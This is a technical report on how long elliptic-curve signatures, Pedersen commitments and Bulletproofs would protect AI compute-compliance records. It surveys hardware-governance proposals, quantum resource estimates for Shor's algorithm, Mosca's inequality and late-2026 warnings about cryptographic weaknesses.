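# Quantum durability of elliptic-curve signatures, Pedersen commitments and Bulletproofs in long-lived AI compute compliance records

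## What a compute compliance record contains and how long it must stay reliable

A compute compliance record is a file that lets an outsider check how much computing a fleet of AI chips did over some period. Several proposals for governing AI depend on such files. The amount of computation used to train a model is a rough guide to what the model can do, and training at the frontier takes thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. These chips, called accelerators, are processors such as GPUs that are built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Companies that operate them tend to treat the exact amount of computing they do as a business secret, so a useful record has to let a regulator verify that the total stayed under a limit without revealing the total.

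The usual cryptographic tools for compute compliance records are elliptic-curve signatures, Pedersen commitments and Bulletproofs. All three rely on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem. A large enough quantum computer would solve it, and a new method for ordinary computers might too. Accelerators run for years, and somebody may want to consult their records decades later, so the problem could become solvable while the records still matter.

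### Building one record

For example, a counter on an accelerator chip tallies arithmetic operations, and at midnight the chip issues a reading, which is a signed statement of its serial number, the date and how much computing it did that day. A digital signature is a short string that only the holder of a secret number (the private key) can produce for a given message, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. The signature ties the reading to a particular chip and exposes later edits.

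Before signing, the chip passes the message through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint called a hash. Changing one digit of the message gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two messages with the same hash. The operator can put the hash of each day's file into the next day's file, so that the removal of a day's file can be detected.

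Signatures rely on a calculation that is easy to do but infeasible to reverse. An elliptic-curve group, which is a set of points with a rule for adding any two to get another point in the set, provides one. Adding *a* copies of a public point G together gives *a*G, and a computer can do this by repeated doubling in a few hundred steps, even when *a* has nearly 80 digits. Finding *a* from G and H = *a*G is the discrete logarithm problem. On the common 256-bit curves, the standard general method for ordinary computers takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A chip's private key is such an *a* and its public key is *a*G, so anyone who can compute discrete logarithms can work out the private key from the public one and sign anything as the chip.

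The operator does not want to publish the count, and publishes a commitment to it instead. A commitment is a value that fixes a number without revealing it. Its opening, which the operator keeps, consists of the number and a random value that went into the calculation. A commitment is hiding if it reveals nothing about the number before somebody opens it, and binding if nobody can open it to two different numbers. The Pedersen commitment to a count *m* is

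C = *m*G + *r*H

where *r* is a fresh random number and G and H are public points for which nobody knows the *a* in H = *a*G. Its hiding is perfect. For every other count there exists exactly one random value that would have produced the same C, so C on its own favours no count over any other, and more computing power does not help. Its binding is weaker, since finding that other random value is as hard as finding *a*, and no harder.

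Pedersen commitments also add up:

C₁ + C₂ = (*m*₁G + *r*₁H) + (*m*₂G + *r*₂H) = (*m*₁ + *m*₂)G + (*r*₁ + *r*₂)H

The right-hand side is an ordinary Pedersen commitment to the sum of the two counts, whose randomness is the sum of the two random values. If three chips report 80, 75 and 60 with random values 5, 11 and 3, anyone can add the three published points, and the operator can open the result as 215 with randomness 19 without revealing the individual counts to outsiders. Real random values have as many digits as a private key. *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024) relies on the same property to combine commitments to whole arrays of numbers in AI inference.

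If the chip signs the bare count, everyone who checks the signature sees the count. The operator could keep the signed count private and publish only a commitment, but then nobody else could tell whether the two match. The simplest solution is for the chip to check the operator's commitment against its own counter, then sign the commitment, serial number and date together. The signed commitment then goes into the public file, and the count stays hidden. Alternatively, the operator could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the private signed count matches the public commitment without revealing the count.

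The last part of the record is the claim about the limit. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes two ways for a regulator or user to rely on a commitment. The company can open the commitment, or it can keep the total secret by using the commitment inside a zero-knowledge proof. The proof needed here is a range proof, which shows that a committed number lies between two bounds and reveals nothing else about it. Bulletproofs are short range proofs for Pedersen commitments, and *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2023) already uses the two together to check bounds on values that participants keep private.

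To show that a total M is at most a limit L, the regulator computes LG − C, a commitment to L − M, and the operator proves that L − M lies between 0 and 2⁶⁴ − 1. If M were over the limit, L − M would be negative. Arithmetic in the group wraps around, so a slightly negative number becomes a positive number far too large for 64 bits, and no honest proof exists. The same wrap-around would let an operator include a "negative" reading to lower the total. The chip's signature over each commitment prevents this, so one range proof on the total is enough.

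Common Bulletproof software handles numbers of up to 64 bits, which is too few for a compute limit of 10²⁶ operations, or about 2⁸⁶. Even one chip-day doesn't fit. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of an NVIDIA H100, a chip performs 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations in a day, nearly five times what 64 bits can hold. So the record has to count in coarser units. Any unit above about 5.4 million operations would make the limit fit, and 10¹² operations is a convenient size that leaves plenty of room. The limit then becomes 10¹⁴ units, or about 2⁴⁷, and a chip-day becomes 86.4 million units. Rounding a chip-day reading to the nearest unit changes it by less than one part in a hundred million.

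Two parties have reason to attack the finished record. An operator who went over the limit may want to falsify it by opening a commitment to a smaller number, forging a chip's reading or faking a range proof. Binding commitments, signatures and sound range proofs prevent these attacks, but all three fail once somebody can compute discrete logarithms. A rival, such as a competing company or a foreign state, may copy the record and try to read it, since daily counts would show when large training runs started and how big they were. The hiding property of Pedersen commitments prevents this and does not depend on discrete logarithms, so the rival would do better to steal the openings, or to intercept them under encryption that may one day be broken.

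None of this makes the counter honest. Cryptography preserves whatever number the chip reported, including a wrong one.

### Proposals, and what exists

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an influential early design in which chips take snapshots of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) at random moments and hash them, rather than counting operations. The chip either stores the hash or signs it and sends it to a server that the inspectors trust. Later the operator hands over a transcript of the training run, and the two sides check that this training would have produced those weights. Shavit lists total training compute first among the things inspectors could learn this way. For an owner of 100,000 chips, each taking a snapshot every ten days on average, Shavit calculates that 60 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run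 of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations within 30 days of its end. Much of the evidence is in hashes and the physical chips, so this design should be weakened less than a purely remote one if discrete logarithms become easy to compute, although the firmware that takes the snapshots still depends on the chipmaker's signature.

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, comes much closer to the record above. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) introduced the idea, and a companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), works out the engineering. A small auditable processor sits with the accelerator in a secure enclosure and logs the operations of that accelerator and of every other accelerator whose output could have influenced the local data. The log stores a 16-byte identifier and a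 12-byte counter for each accelerator, so it takes about 30 megabytes for a cluster of a million. Data that leaves the cluster can carry a signed certificate with the log attached.

The log records operations from each source separately to avoid double counting. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and passes the result to a second, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. With a single running tally, the first chip would add the returned 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. Adding up each chip's daily count of its own work would also avoid double counting, but it wouldn't show which training run the work belonged to. Petrie and Aarne write that updates to the processor should "ideally" have quantum-resistant signatures and that the hardware for public-key cryptography should "ideally" be quantum-secure.

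Other proposals need a similar record but don't specify its form. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests certificates that state the amount of computation behind them, for example in GPU-hours. If inspectors know how many chips an operator has, and the operator claims to have run them nearly all the time, the operator must disclose every certificate to account for the total computation. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants AI companies to report regularly how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research and outside customers, with third-party auditors checking the reports. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposed international agreements and found compute usage reporting in five, on-chip verification in four and cryptographic proof of training in four.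 Only two of the eight include all three.

These are mostly proposals about what to report. This report assumes that engineers would keep the totals private with Pedersen commitments and Bulletproofs, which are the natural choice, although the agreements don't prescribe them. Elliptic-curve signatures are less hypothetical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews a metering design that would spread thousands of small security blocks across a chip, each with its own circuit for checking elliptic-curve signatures on licences.

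No operator today produces the full record. Ansari classifies on-chip metering as "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototypes, and notes that the EU, US and UK have all relied on companies' self-reported compute figures. H100s already contain operation counters, but NVIDIA built them for debugging and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest of three options against a dishonest operator. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes flexHEGs as conceptual, though it would give them a role in a global "pause button". Little had changed by December 2026, when *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, judged the technical tools not ready to deploy.

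The closest system in use is NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and relies on attestation, in which a chip signs statements about itself. Its purpose is to establish a chip's identity and location for export-control audits. It also lets customers monitor chip performance (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports*, 2026). On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said it would make the free tool compulsory for cloud companies outside the US that rent out GPUs. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) describes this as part of a wider compliance push. Attestation is therefore already in use across a large fleet, but the tool's reported features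 do not include a committed total or a range proof.

The cryptographic parts work together in a related field, billing for language models. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) describes a prototype that lets customers check their bills. It signs receipts with an elliptic-curve scheme, commits to the accounts and proves in zero knowledge that the charges are right. Signing took about 0.8 milliseconds per receipt with the key in isolation, and preparing and computing a proof took about 148 milliseconds per call. Such times would be negligible for an accelerator that signs once a day.

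Power and current readings taken from outside the chip would be a poor replacement for a compute total signed by the chip. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden computation a power trace fails to rule out. For NVIDIA A100s the worst case was 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity, which is no constraint. It fell to 0.059 only under the most restrictive assumptions, which gave the inspector extra powers such as re-running the declared work. Recognising the type of work is easier. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) caught all 188 episodes of training disguised among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, though an operator who trains during the calibration recording can defeat the monitor without setting off an alarm. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually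 Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic in and out of a cluster as raw evidence of compute use, which could back up a signed total.

### How long chips serve and records last

Estimates of an accelerator's working life depend on how it is defined. Fortune (2026) reports that large cloud companies write off their GPUs over roughly five or six years, while a critic in the same article puts the economic life at about three. CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* also argues that chips' real lives are shorter than the companies' accounts imply. SiliconANGLE disagrees and expects old training chips to move to lighter work such as inference (running finished models) and write-off periods to settle at about five years.

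Retirement dates suggest longer service lives. Ornn Compute's *On GPU Depreciation* cites Microsoft's Azure, which withdrew several generations of GPU servers seven to nine years after the chips' launch. A unit that Azure bought two years after launch served two years less. The longer figures matter more here than the economic ones, because a chip that no longer pays for itself at the frontier can still do work that a compliance record needs to count. Six years is a reasonable middle value for service life.

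The EU AI Act and California's 2025 law on frontier AI set shorter retention periods than most people planning a treaty would want, and neither requires readings signed by chips. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must keep its technical documentation for ten years after the system reaches the market, and its automatic logs for at least six months. A provider of general-purpose models from outside the EU generally needs a representative there, who must keep the model's technical documentation, including the computation used in training, for ten years. California's law requires developers who publish a redacted safety document to keep the unredacted information for five years.

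The technical proposals are designed around months of records. Shavit's inspectors look for violations in "the past few months", and Petrie and Aarne want enough memory on the device for months of logs. But their designs also give reasons to keep copies longer. One is to run improved detection software over old logs and find breaches that earlier software missed. Another is to enforce a rule against chaining runs together. If hardware halts at 10²⁶ operations and imposes a three-month wait before each restart, reaching 10²⁷ takes at least 30 months, and an inspector who suspects such a chain needs records for all of it. A treaty might also require old totals to be kept for as long as the corresponding models remain in use. No current law requires a retention period of 20 years, which is twice the longest of the legal duties above, so that figure is an assumption about what a serious agreement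 would demand.

The reference fleet used for comparisons has 100,000 accelerators, each of which produces one signed and committed reading a day for six years, and its operator makes one range proof per quarter. That gives 100,000 × 365 × 6 = 219 million readings and 24 range proofs. The cryptographic record for all six years takes up about 21 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. With 64-byte signatures, 32-byte commitments and 672-byte Bulletproofs, the signatures take up 14 gigabytes, the commitments 7 gigabytes and all the range proofs together 16 kilobytes.

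At H100 speed, the fleet would pass 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days, so a quarterly limit would have to be higher than that or cover only some of the fleet's work. The units still suffice, because six years at full speed would come to about 2⁵⁴ of them.

### Mosca's inequality

The cryptographer Michele Mosca gave the standard test for whether a system has to change its cryptography yet. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, warned that systems needing long-term confidentiality should migrate even sooner than others. The inequality that carries Mosca's name turns the warning into arithmetic. Let X be the number of years a record must hold, Y the years it takes to migrate to new cryptography, and Z the years until the break, the moment when some party can compute discrete logarithms in the group that the record uses. If

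X + Y > Z

then some records will still be in use when their protection fails.

For a single record that an operator makes at the start of 2027 and keeps for 20 years, X is 20 and the danger is any break before 2047. Y enters because the operator goes on making records of the old kind until new hardware has replaced the old. Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years for accelerators with a built-in guarantee processor to displace those without one at the frontier. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of development for on-chip mechanisms and four more for wide deployment, or 5.5 to 8 years. Both figures are for adding new hardware, so they are pessimistic for any chip whose signature scheme a firmware update can change. Taking the whole range, 3.7 to 8 years, with migration starting in 2027:

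| Years each record must hold | Basis | Danger to a record from the start of 2027 if the break comes before | Danger to the last old-style record if the break comes before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | EU minimum for logs | mid-2027 | 2031–2035 |
| 10 | EU technical documentation | 2037 | 2040–2045 |
| 20 | Assumption | 2047 | 2050–2055 |

The retention period accounts for most of the differences in this table. An operator who starts migrating now and keeps logs for six months is safe unless quantum computers break elliptic curves within about eight years. If the records must last 20 years, the operator needs elliptic curves to stay secure into the 2050s.

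The inequality is stricter for secrets than for evidence. A rival who has copied an encrypted file can wait for the break and then read it, and the owner can do nothing after the copying to prevent this. A signed total is at risk only if someone has to rely on it after the break, and even then it may remain reliable if the operator or regulator fixed its content and date beforehand by a more durable method. Because they have to do this before the break, they most need to estimate Z, the time until the break, which is the only number in the inequality that no operator or regulator controls.

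## Google's 2026 circuits for solving elliptic-curve discrete logarithms

The time until the break depends on how large a quantum computer the attack needs and how soon somebody can build one. In March 2026, Google's quantum computing group calculated in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman et al., 2026) that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could solve a discrete logarithm on a 256-bit elliptic curve in minutes. The group compared this with an earlier estimate of about 9 million. Its work reduces the number of qubits needed for an attack that Peter Shor published in 1994.

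### How Shor's algorithm finds *a*

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. A register of *m* ordinary bits holds one of 2ᵐ numbers, but *m* qubits can hold a superposition, a weighted combination of all of them. The weights, called amplitudes, can be negative or complex, so they can cancel. Measuring the register destroys the superposition and gives one number at random, and numbers whose amplitudes are larger in magnitude are more likely. A quantum computer therefore can't try every *a* and print the right one. Shor's algorithm makes the amplitudes of useless answers cancel, so that a measurement is likely to give a useful one.

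Let *n* be the number of points in the group, about 2²⁵⁶, and let H = *a*G be the point whose logarithm the attacker wants. All arithmetic on *x*, *y* and *a* wraps around at *n*, as hours do at twelve ("mod *n*"). Dallaire-Demers, Doyle and Foo (2025), in *Brace for impact*, set out the ideal version of the algorithm, which runs as follows:

1. Put two registers into an equal superposition of all pairs (*x*, *y*), with both numbers running from 0 to *n* − 1.
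2. Compute the point *x*G + *y*H in a third register. Because H = *a*G, this point equals (*x* + *ay*)G.
3. Measure the third register. The result is some point *c*G, and only the pairs with *x* + *ay* = *c* (mod *n*) remain in the superposition. They form a regular pattern, since raising *y* by 1 and lowering *x* by *a* leads from one such pair to the next. That step, (−*a*, 1), is the hidden period.
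4. Apply a quantum Fourier transform, which turns a repeating pattern into its frequencies, to the first two registers.
5. Measure them. The result is a pair (*u*, *v*) with *v* = *au* (mod *n*), and an ordinary computer divides *v* by *u* to get *a*.

The Fourier transform works here because, apart from a factor that doesn't affect the probabilities, the amplitude of an outcome (*u*, *v*) is proportional to the sum of

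exp(2πi · *y*(*v* − *au*)/*n*)

over all *y* from 0 to *n* − 1. If *v* = *au* (mod *n*), every term is 1 and the terms add up. For any other *v* the terms point in evenly spaced directions around a circle and cancel to zero. The number *c* has dropped out, so it doesn't matter which point the third register gave.

For example, take a group of 7 points with *a* = 3, and suppose the measurement in step 3 gives *c* = 5. The remaining pairs are (5, 0), (2, 1), (6, 2), (3, 3), (0, 4), (4, 5) and (1, 6). The final measurement might then give (*u*, *v*) = (4, 5). Dividing 5 by 4 gives *a* = 3 (mod 7), because 3 × 4 = 12, which is 5 more than 7. The result is useless only if *u* = 0, which has probability 1/*n*, negligible for a real curve. The attacker can check the answer by computing *a*G on an ordinary computer.

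Practical versions instead use registers whose size is a power of two, so the frequencies are slightly imprecise and the ordinary computer has more work to do at the end. They also feed in *x* and *y* a few bits at a time and reuse the same qubits, so the two long registers add almost nothing to the number of qubits needed.

The serious disagreements are about hardware, not the mathematics. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) contains a proof, written in the proof-checking language Lean, that a circuit of about 2,330 error-corrected qubits recovers a private key on P-256, a standard 256-bit curve, with probability at least 2/3. In a compliance record, the calculation is the same whether H, the point whose discrete logarithm is sought, is a chip's public key or the second public point in a Pedersen commitment.

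### What the calculation costs

Nearly all the work is in step 2. Computing *x*G + *y*H one bit at a time takes 512 additions of points precomputed on an ordinary computer. Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, describes the usual shortcut of processing 16 bits at once by looking up the right point in a table of 65,536. That leaves 32 additions. A table lookup replaces the first, and extra work on an ordinary computer at the end replaces the last three, so 28 remain. Each addition involves a division modulo a 256-bit prime, which accounts for most of its computation.

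Researchers measure this computation by the number of Toffoli gates it uses. A Toffoli gate flips one bit if two others are both 1, which makes it a reversible version of the logical AND. Quantum arithmetic has to be reversible because a discarded intermediate result would stay entangled with the data and spoil the cancellation in step 4. Toffoli gates require a lot of resources because each one uses up specially prepared "magic states" that the machine has to make during the computation.

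The other measure of the resources a circuit needs is the number of logical qubits. A physical qubit is a piece of hardware, such as a superconducting circuit or a single atom, and on a good machine roughly one operation in a thousand goes wrong. A logical qubit is an error-corrected qubit spread over many physical ones. Measuring the data qubits directly would destroy their superposition. *Neutral atom quantum computing* (2026) explains that the machine instead entangles auxiliary qubits with the data qubits and measures only the auxiliary ones, which gives information about the errors and none about the data. This helps only if the physical error rate is below a certain threshold, because above it, adding qubits makes errors more likely.

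The longer a calculation is, the more reliable each logical qubit has to be. In *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?*, Guang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) multiply the number of logical qubits by the number of Toffoli gates, and require the error rate per qubit and gate to stay well below one over the product. One of Google's two circuits uses at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other uses at most 1,450 and 70 million. The product is about 10¹¹ for both, so error correction has to reduce the error rate from one in a thousand to well below one in a hundred billion. This is why Google's estimate allows about 400 physical qubits for each logical one.

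The machine cannot move on from a Toffoli gate until its control electronics have reacted to a measurement. To estimate the running time, Babbush and colleagues assume this reaction takes 10 microseconds and add 50% for overheads. At 15 microseconds per gate, 70 million gates take about 18 minutes and 90 million about 23.

They also assume a superconducting chip on which each qubit connects to four neighbours, with an error rate of one in a thousand and an error-correction cycle of one microsecond. In the companion blog post, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) describe these assumptions as consistent with some of Google's flagship processors. That description is fair for individual qubits, but nobody has made hundreds of thousands of them work together at that quality. The Google paper mentions more ambitious designs that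 need only around 100,000 superconducting qubits, but these require seven connections per qubit, some of them long-range, and the paper describes the larger, simpler machine as the more likely engineering path.

Google withheld the circuits and published a zero-knowledge proof that it has them. In June, Schrottenloher published open circuits that support Google's figures, using about 1.5% more qubits and slightly fewer Toffoli gates than Google's.

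Both sets of figures are for secp256k1, the curve Bitcoin uses. Its prime is very close to a power of two, so the arithmetic takes unusually few gates. A compliance record might well use a different curve. Schrottenloher's circuits for an arbitrary prime need the same number of qubits and about 46% more Toffoli gates, or 84 to 106 million in total. Google's assumed machine would still run them in under half an hour.

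### Other estimates, and the 384-bit curve

Other proposed machines are smaller than Google's but slower. In *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026) design a computer whose qubits are single atoms held in place by laser light. Lasers can also move the atoms, so any qubit can interact with any other. This allows error-correcting codes that need far fewer physical qubits for each logical qubit, including one that encodes 1,480 logical qubits in 5,278 physical ones. However, they assume an error-correction cycle of one millisecond, a thousand times as long as Google's. Häner, Tripier and colleagues (2026) make a similar trade-off with trapped ions in *Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days*.

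Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, seem to achieve both a small machine and a short running time. Cat qubits are superconducting circuits designed to make bit-flips, one of the two basic kinds of error, very rare. They assume no bit-flips during the calculation. For their main example, breaking the older RSA-2048 encryption, this means about a century between flips, which is far longer than anything measured. If flips came about once an hour, the machine for RSA-2048 would have to be twice as big.

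Other researchers have worked on the circuit alone. Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher (2026), in *Reducing the Number of Qubits in Quantum Discrete Logarithms on Elliptic Curves*, saved qubits by using far more gates. *ECC Attack Circuit Drops to 835 Logical Qubits* (Ivezic, 2026) reports a circuit that needs only 835 logical qubits but about 20 times as many gates as Google's. Guang and colleagues split the attack into 102 shorter runs. Each run needs only a quarter as much error-free computation (measured by qubits times gates), but the total work is nearly nine times that of their baseline, the trapped-ion circuit with retries included.

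| Date | Estimate | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Standard early design | about 2,300 | about 130 billion | – | – |
| 2020 | Häner's earlier design | 2,124 | about 1 billion | – | – |
| 2023 | Litinski's photonic design | about twice Google's | 200 million | about 9 million | – |
| Feb 2026 | Chevignard and colleagues | 1,193 | 22 runs of 540 billion | – | – |
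| Mar 2026 | Babbush and colleagues, fewer qubits | 1,200 | 90 million | under 500,000 | 23 minutes |
| Mar 2026 | Babbush and colleagues, fewer gates | 1,450 | 70 million | under 500,000 | 18 minutes |
| Mar 2026 | Cain and colleagues, neutral atoms | as Google's | as Google's | 10,000–26,000 | 10 days at the fastest |
| Jul 2026 | Circuit reported by Ivezic | 835 | 1.7 billion | – | – |
| Sep 2026 | Häner and colleagues, trapped ions | 1,450 | 40 million | 19,397 | 25.7 days, 63% success |
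| Oct 2026 | Pappalardo and colleagues, cat qubits | 1,462 | 58 million | 29,588 | 62 minutes |
| Nov 2026 | Guang and colleagues | 1,246 | 102 runs of 11.9 million | – | – |

All rows are for 256-bit curves. The hardware assumptions differ between rows, and the three designs with fewer than 30,000 physical qubits come from teams at companies that work on the type of machine each design assumes. The physical-qubit figures are therefore less trustworthy than the gate counts, which other people can check and in several cases have checked. Since 2017, the number of Toffoli gates has fallen by a factor of about 3,000, while the number of logical qubits in the same circuits has fallen by less than half.

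The qubit and gate counts can probably be reduced further. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes an open contest in which more than a hundred people and their AI agents competed to shrink the circuit for a single point addition. By late July 2026 they had cut the product of qubits and gates to about half of Google's figure, and later entries cut it by another 16%. Another entry, designed to minimize qubits rather than gates, needs 813 qubits, slightly fewer than the 835-qubit circuit. The contest counts qubits and gates slightly differently, because one of the two points being added is an ordinary number rather than a superposition. A version closer to what the attack needs is still below Google's figures for both.

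Many chips sign with the 384-bit curve P-384 instead. *Resource analysis of Shor's elliptic curve algorithm with an improved quantum adder* (Gu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates that attacking a curve of that size takes 4.2 billion Toffoli gates and about 17 logical qubits per bit. *Space-Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Resource Estimation* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, April 2026) gives the lowest published qubit count for 384 bits, 1,973 logical qubits, compared with 3,151 for the 2020 design. The 835-qubit circuit comes from a later version of the same work, whose formula implies roughly 1,220 logical qubits for 384 bits.

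These circuits use fewer qubits but take longer to run. Scaling up Schrottenloher's circuit for an arbitrary prime gives an estimate closer to Google's approach. The number of qubits grows in proportion to the key length and the number of gates with its cube, so 384 bits would take roughly 1,800 logical qubits and 360 million Toffoli gates, or an hour and a half on Google's assumed machine. The longer curve multiplies the work for an ordinary computer by 2⁶⁴, but a quantum computer would need only about 1.5 times as many qubits and three or four times as long. That might delay the break slightly, but it does not protect a record that has to last 20 years.

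### Fast and slow machines

Babbush and colleagues divide quantum computers into fast-clock machines, which use superconducting circuits, photons or silicon, and slow-clock machines, which use neutral atoms or trapped ions and take 100 to 1,000 times as long for each basic operation. The difference matters for Bitcoin because a payment exposes the payer's public key for about ten minutes before it becomes final. An attacker with a fast machine could do in advance the half of the calculation that doesn't depend on the key, then finish 9 to 12 minutes after seeing the key, sometimes soon enough to redirect the money. A slow machine could only attack keys that have been public for days or longer.

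An attacker has years to break the signing key behind a compliance record. Bitcoin users can keep a public key hidden behind a hash until they spend, but the outsiders who check a chip's readings need its public key for as long as they rely on the record. Both fast and slow quantum computers can therefore attack the key, and the relevant date is when the first machine of either kind is able to break it.

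Speed still limits how many keys an attacker can break. If each accelerator in the reference fleet has its own key, Google's machine would have to run continuously for nearly three and a half years to recover all 100,000. The trapped-ion machine would need about 7,000 years. But the whole record shares some values, most obviously the two public points in the Pedersen commitments. Babbush and colleagues have a separate category for fixed public parameters like these. The attacker runs the quantum computer once and can then reuse the result on an ordinary computer as often as they like, so even the trapped-ion machine, which takes 26 days, would be fast enough.

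### Why hash functions remain usable

Hash functions have no hidden period for Shor's algorithm to find. The best general quantum attack on them is Grover's algorithm, which speeds up brute-force search. It starts with a superposition of all candidates and repeats a step that slightly raises the amplitude of the right one. It takes about √N steps to search N candidates, while an ordinary search takes about N. Finding a message with a given 256-bit hash therefore takes about 2¹²⁸ steps instead of 2²⁵⁶.

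Ordinary computers also need roughly 2¹²⁸ steps to compute a discrete logarithm on a 256-bit curve, which is generally considered out of reach. Quantum steps are far slower and must run one after another, so a million quantum computers working together would finish only a thousand times sooner than one. Babbush and colleagues analyzed Bitcoin mining, which consists of computing hashes, on a quantum computer that could evaluate SHA-256, the standard hash function, in one microsecond. They call this assumption "fantastical", and even so the machine would be over 400 times slower than one commercial mining device.

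*Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026) lists a lower figure for SHA-256, about 2⁸⁵ steps. That matches the usual count for a different attack, a quantum search for *any* two messages with the same hash, which also requires a huge quantum memory. This attack is more relevant when a dishonest operator writes both versions of a file. At a microsecond per step, it would take about a trillion years.

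The hashes that link each day's file to the next should remain secure once quantum computers can break elliptic-curve cryptography, but the signatures on those files won't. Strong symmetric encryption, such as AES-256, should also protect the stored commitment openings, as long as the operator never sent the key using a method that Shor's algorithm breaks.

### Existing machines and forecasts

No existing machine comes close to running any of the circuits in the table. According to Ivezic, the public record for logical qubits in July 2026 was about 96, set in January by the neutral-atom company QuEra. The circuits need 9 to 15 times as many, and those 96 qubits make far too many errors to get through millions of Toffoli gates. In March, Cain and colleagues wrote that the most advanced neutral-atom experiments had performed error-corrected processing on up to 500 physical qubits, with error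 rates a factor of two below the threshold. Experimenters had also trapped 6,100 atoms at once, but without computing anything on them. As of 2025, according to Dallaire-Demers and colleagues, no one had run Shor's algorithm from start to finish even on a toy elliptic curve of the relevant type.

Fewer papers forecast a date than estimate resources. Dallaire-Demers and colleagues combine cost estimates with assumptions about error rates and hardware roadmaps, and their scenarios put the break of a 256-bit curve between 2027 and 2033. The early end looks implausible given the machines just described. The late end is harder to dismiss, particularly since the forecast predates Google's paper. If the break came in 2033, a record made in 2027 would lose its protection after six years, and if migration took until the mid-2030s, even logs kept for only six months would be at risk.

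Some sceptics expect the hardware to take much longer. Ivezic, who runs a quantum-security consultancy and so has little reason to play down the threat, tracks nine capabilities that an attacking machine would need. The number of logical qubits is only one of them, and he writes that the 835-qubit circuit "does not move a date". Żarski and colleagues also judge current devices, with hundreds to a few thousand physical qubits, to be far from a serious threat. The mathematician Gil Kalai has long defended a more radical view, that noise will prevent error correction from ever working at scale. Experiments that ran error correction below the threshold are evidence against this, but so far they have used only hundreds of qubits.

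Forecasts of when quantum computers will break RSA-2048, the traditional benchmark, may be slightly late for elliptic curves. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) compares the published designs and finds that the elliptic-curve attack finishes sooner on every one, though not always with fewer qubits. On cat qubits, it needs about 30% more qubits than the attack on RSA-2048 but runs roughly 70 times faster.

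Researchers also disagree about whether there will be any warning. Dallaire-Demers and colleagues published a series of practice problems, from 6 bits to 256, so that outsiders could track the progress of quantum computers. They call the series imperfect but the best early warning available. Babbush and colleagues doubt that it will give much notice. They think progress comes in jumps, when a design overcomes an obstacle to scaling, and that a team that had overcome all such obstacles might go from 32 bits to 256 in a short time. The resource estimates partly support them, since 256 bits takes only about eight times as many logical qubits as 32, although it takes hundreds of times as many gates.

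The researchers also expect companies and governments to become more secretive as they get closer to a quantum computer that can break elliptic-curve signatures, and think the first sign of one could be cryptocurrency thefts. An inspector who later has to decide whether somebody signed a reading before or after such a computer existed may not know when the first one began working.

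## The December 2026 warning about elliptic curves

Breaking elliptic-curve cryptography may not require a quantum computer. In the first week of December 2026, the US government and two AI companies disclosed that AI models had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, but they didn't name the algorithms. Most of the evidence points to elliptic curves, especially 256-bit curves, the size Bulletproofs usually use.

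### What the agencies and companies announced

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems, such as classified and military networks, to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. Post-quantum algorithms are designed to withstand quantum computers, and NIST, the US standards institute, has standardised several, including ML-KEM for agreeing on encryption keys and ML-DSA for signatures. The NSA explained that AI companies had reported "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

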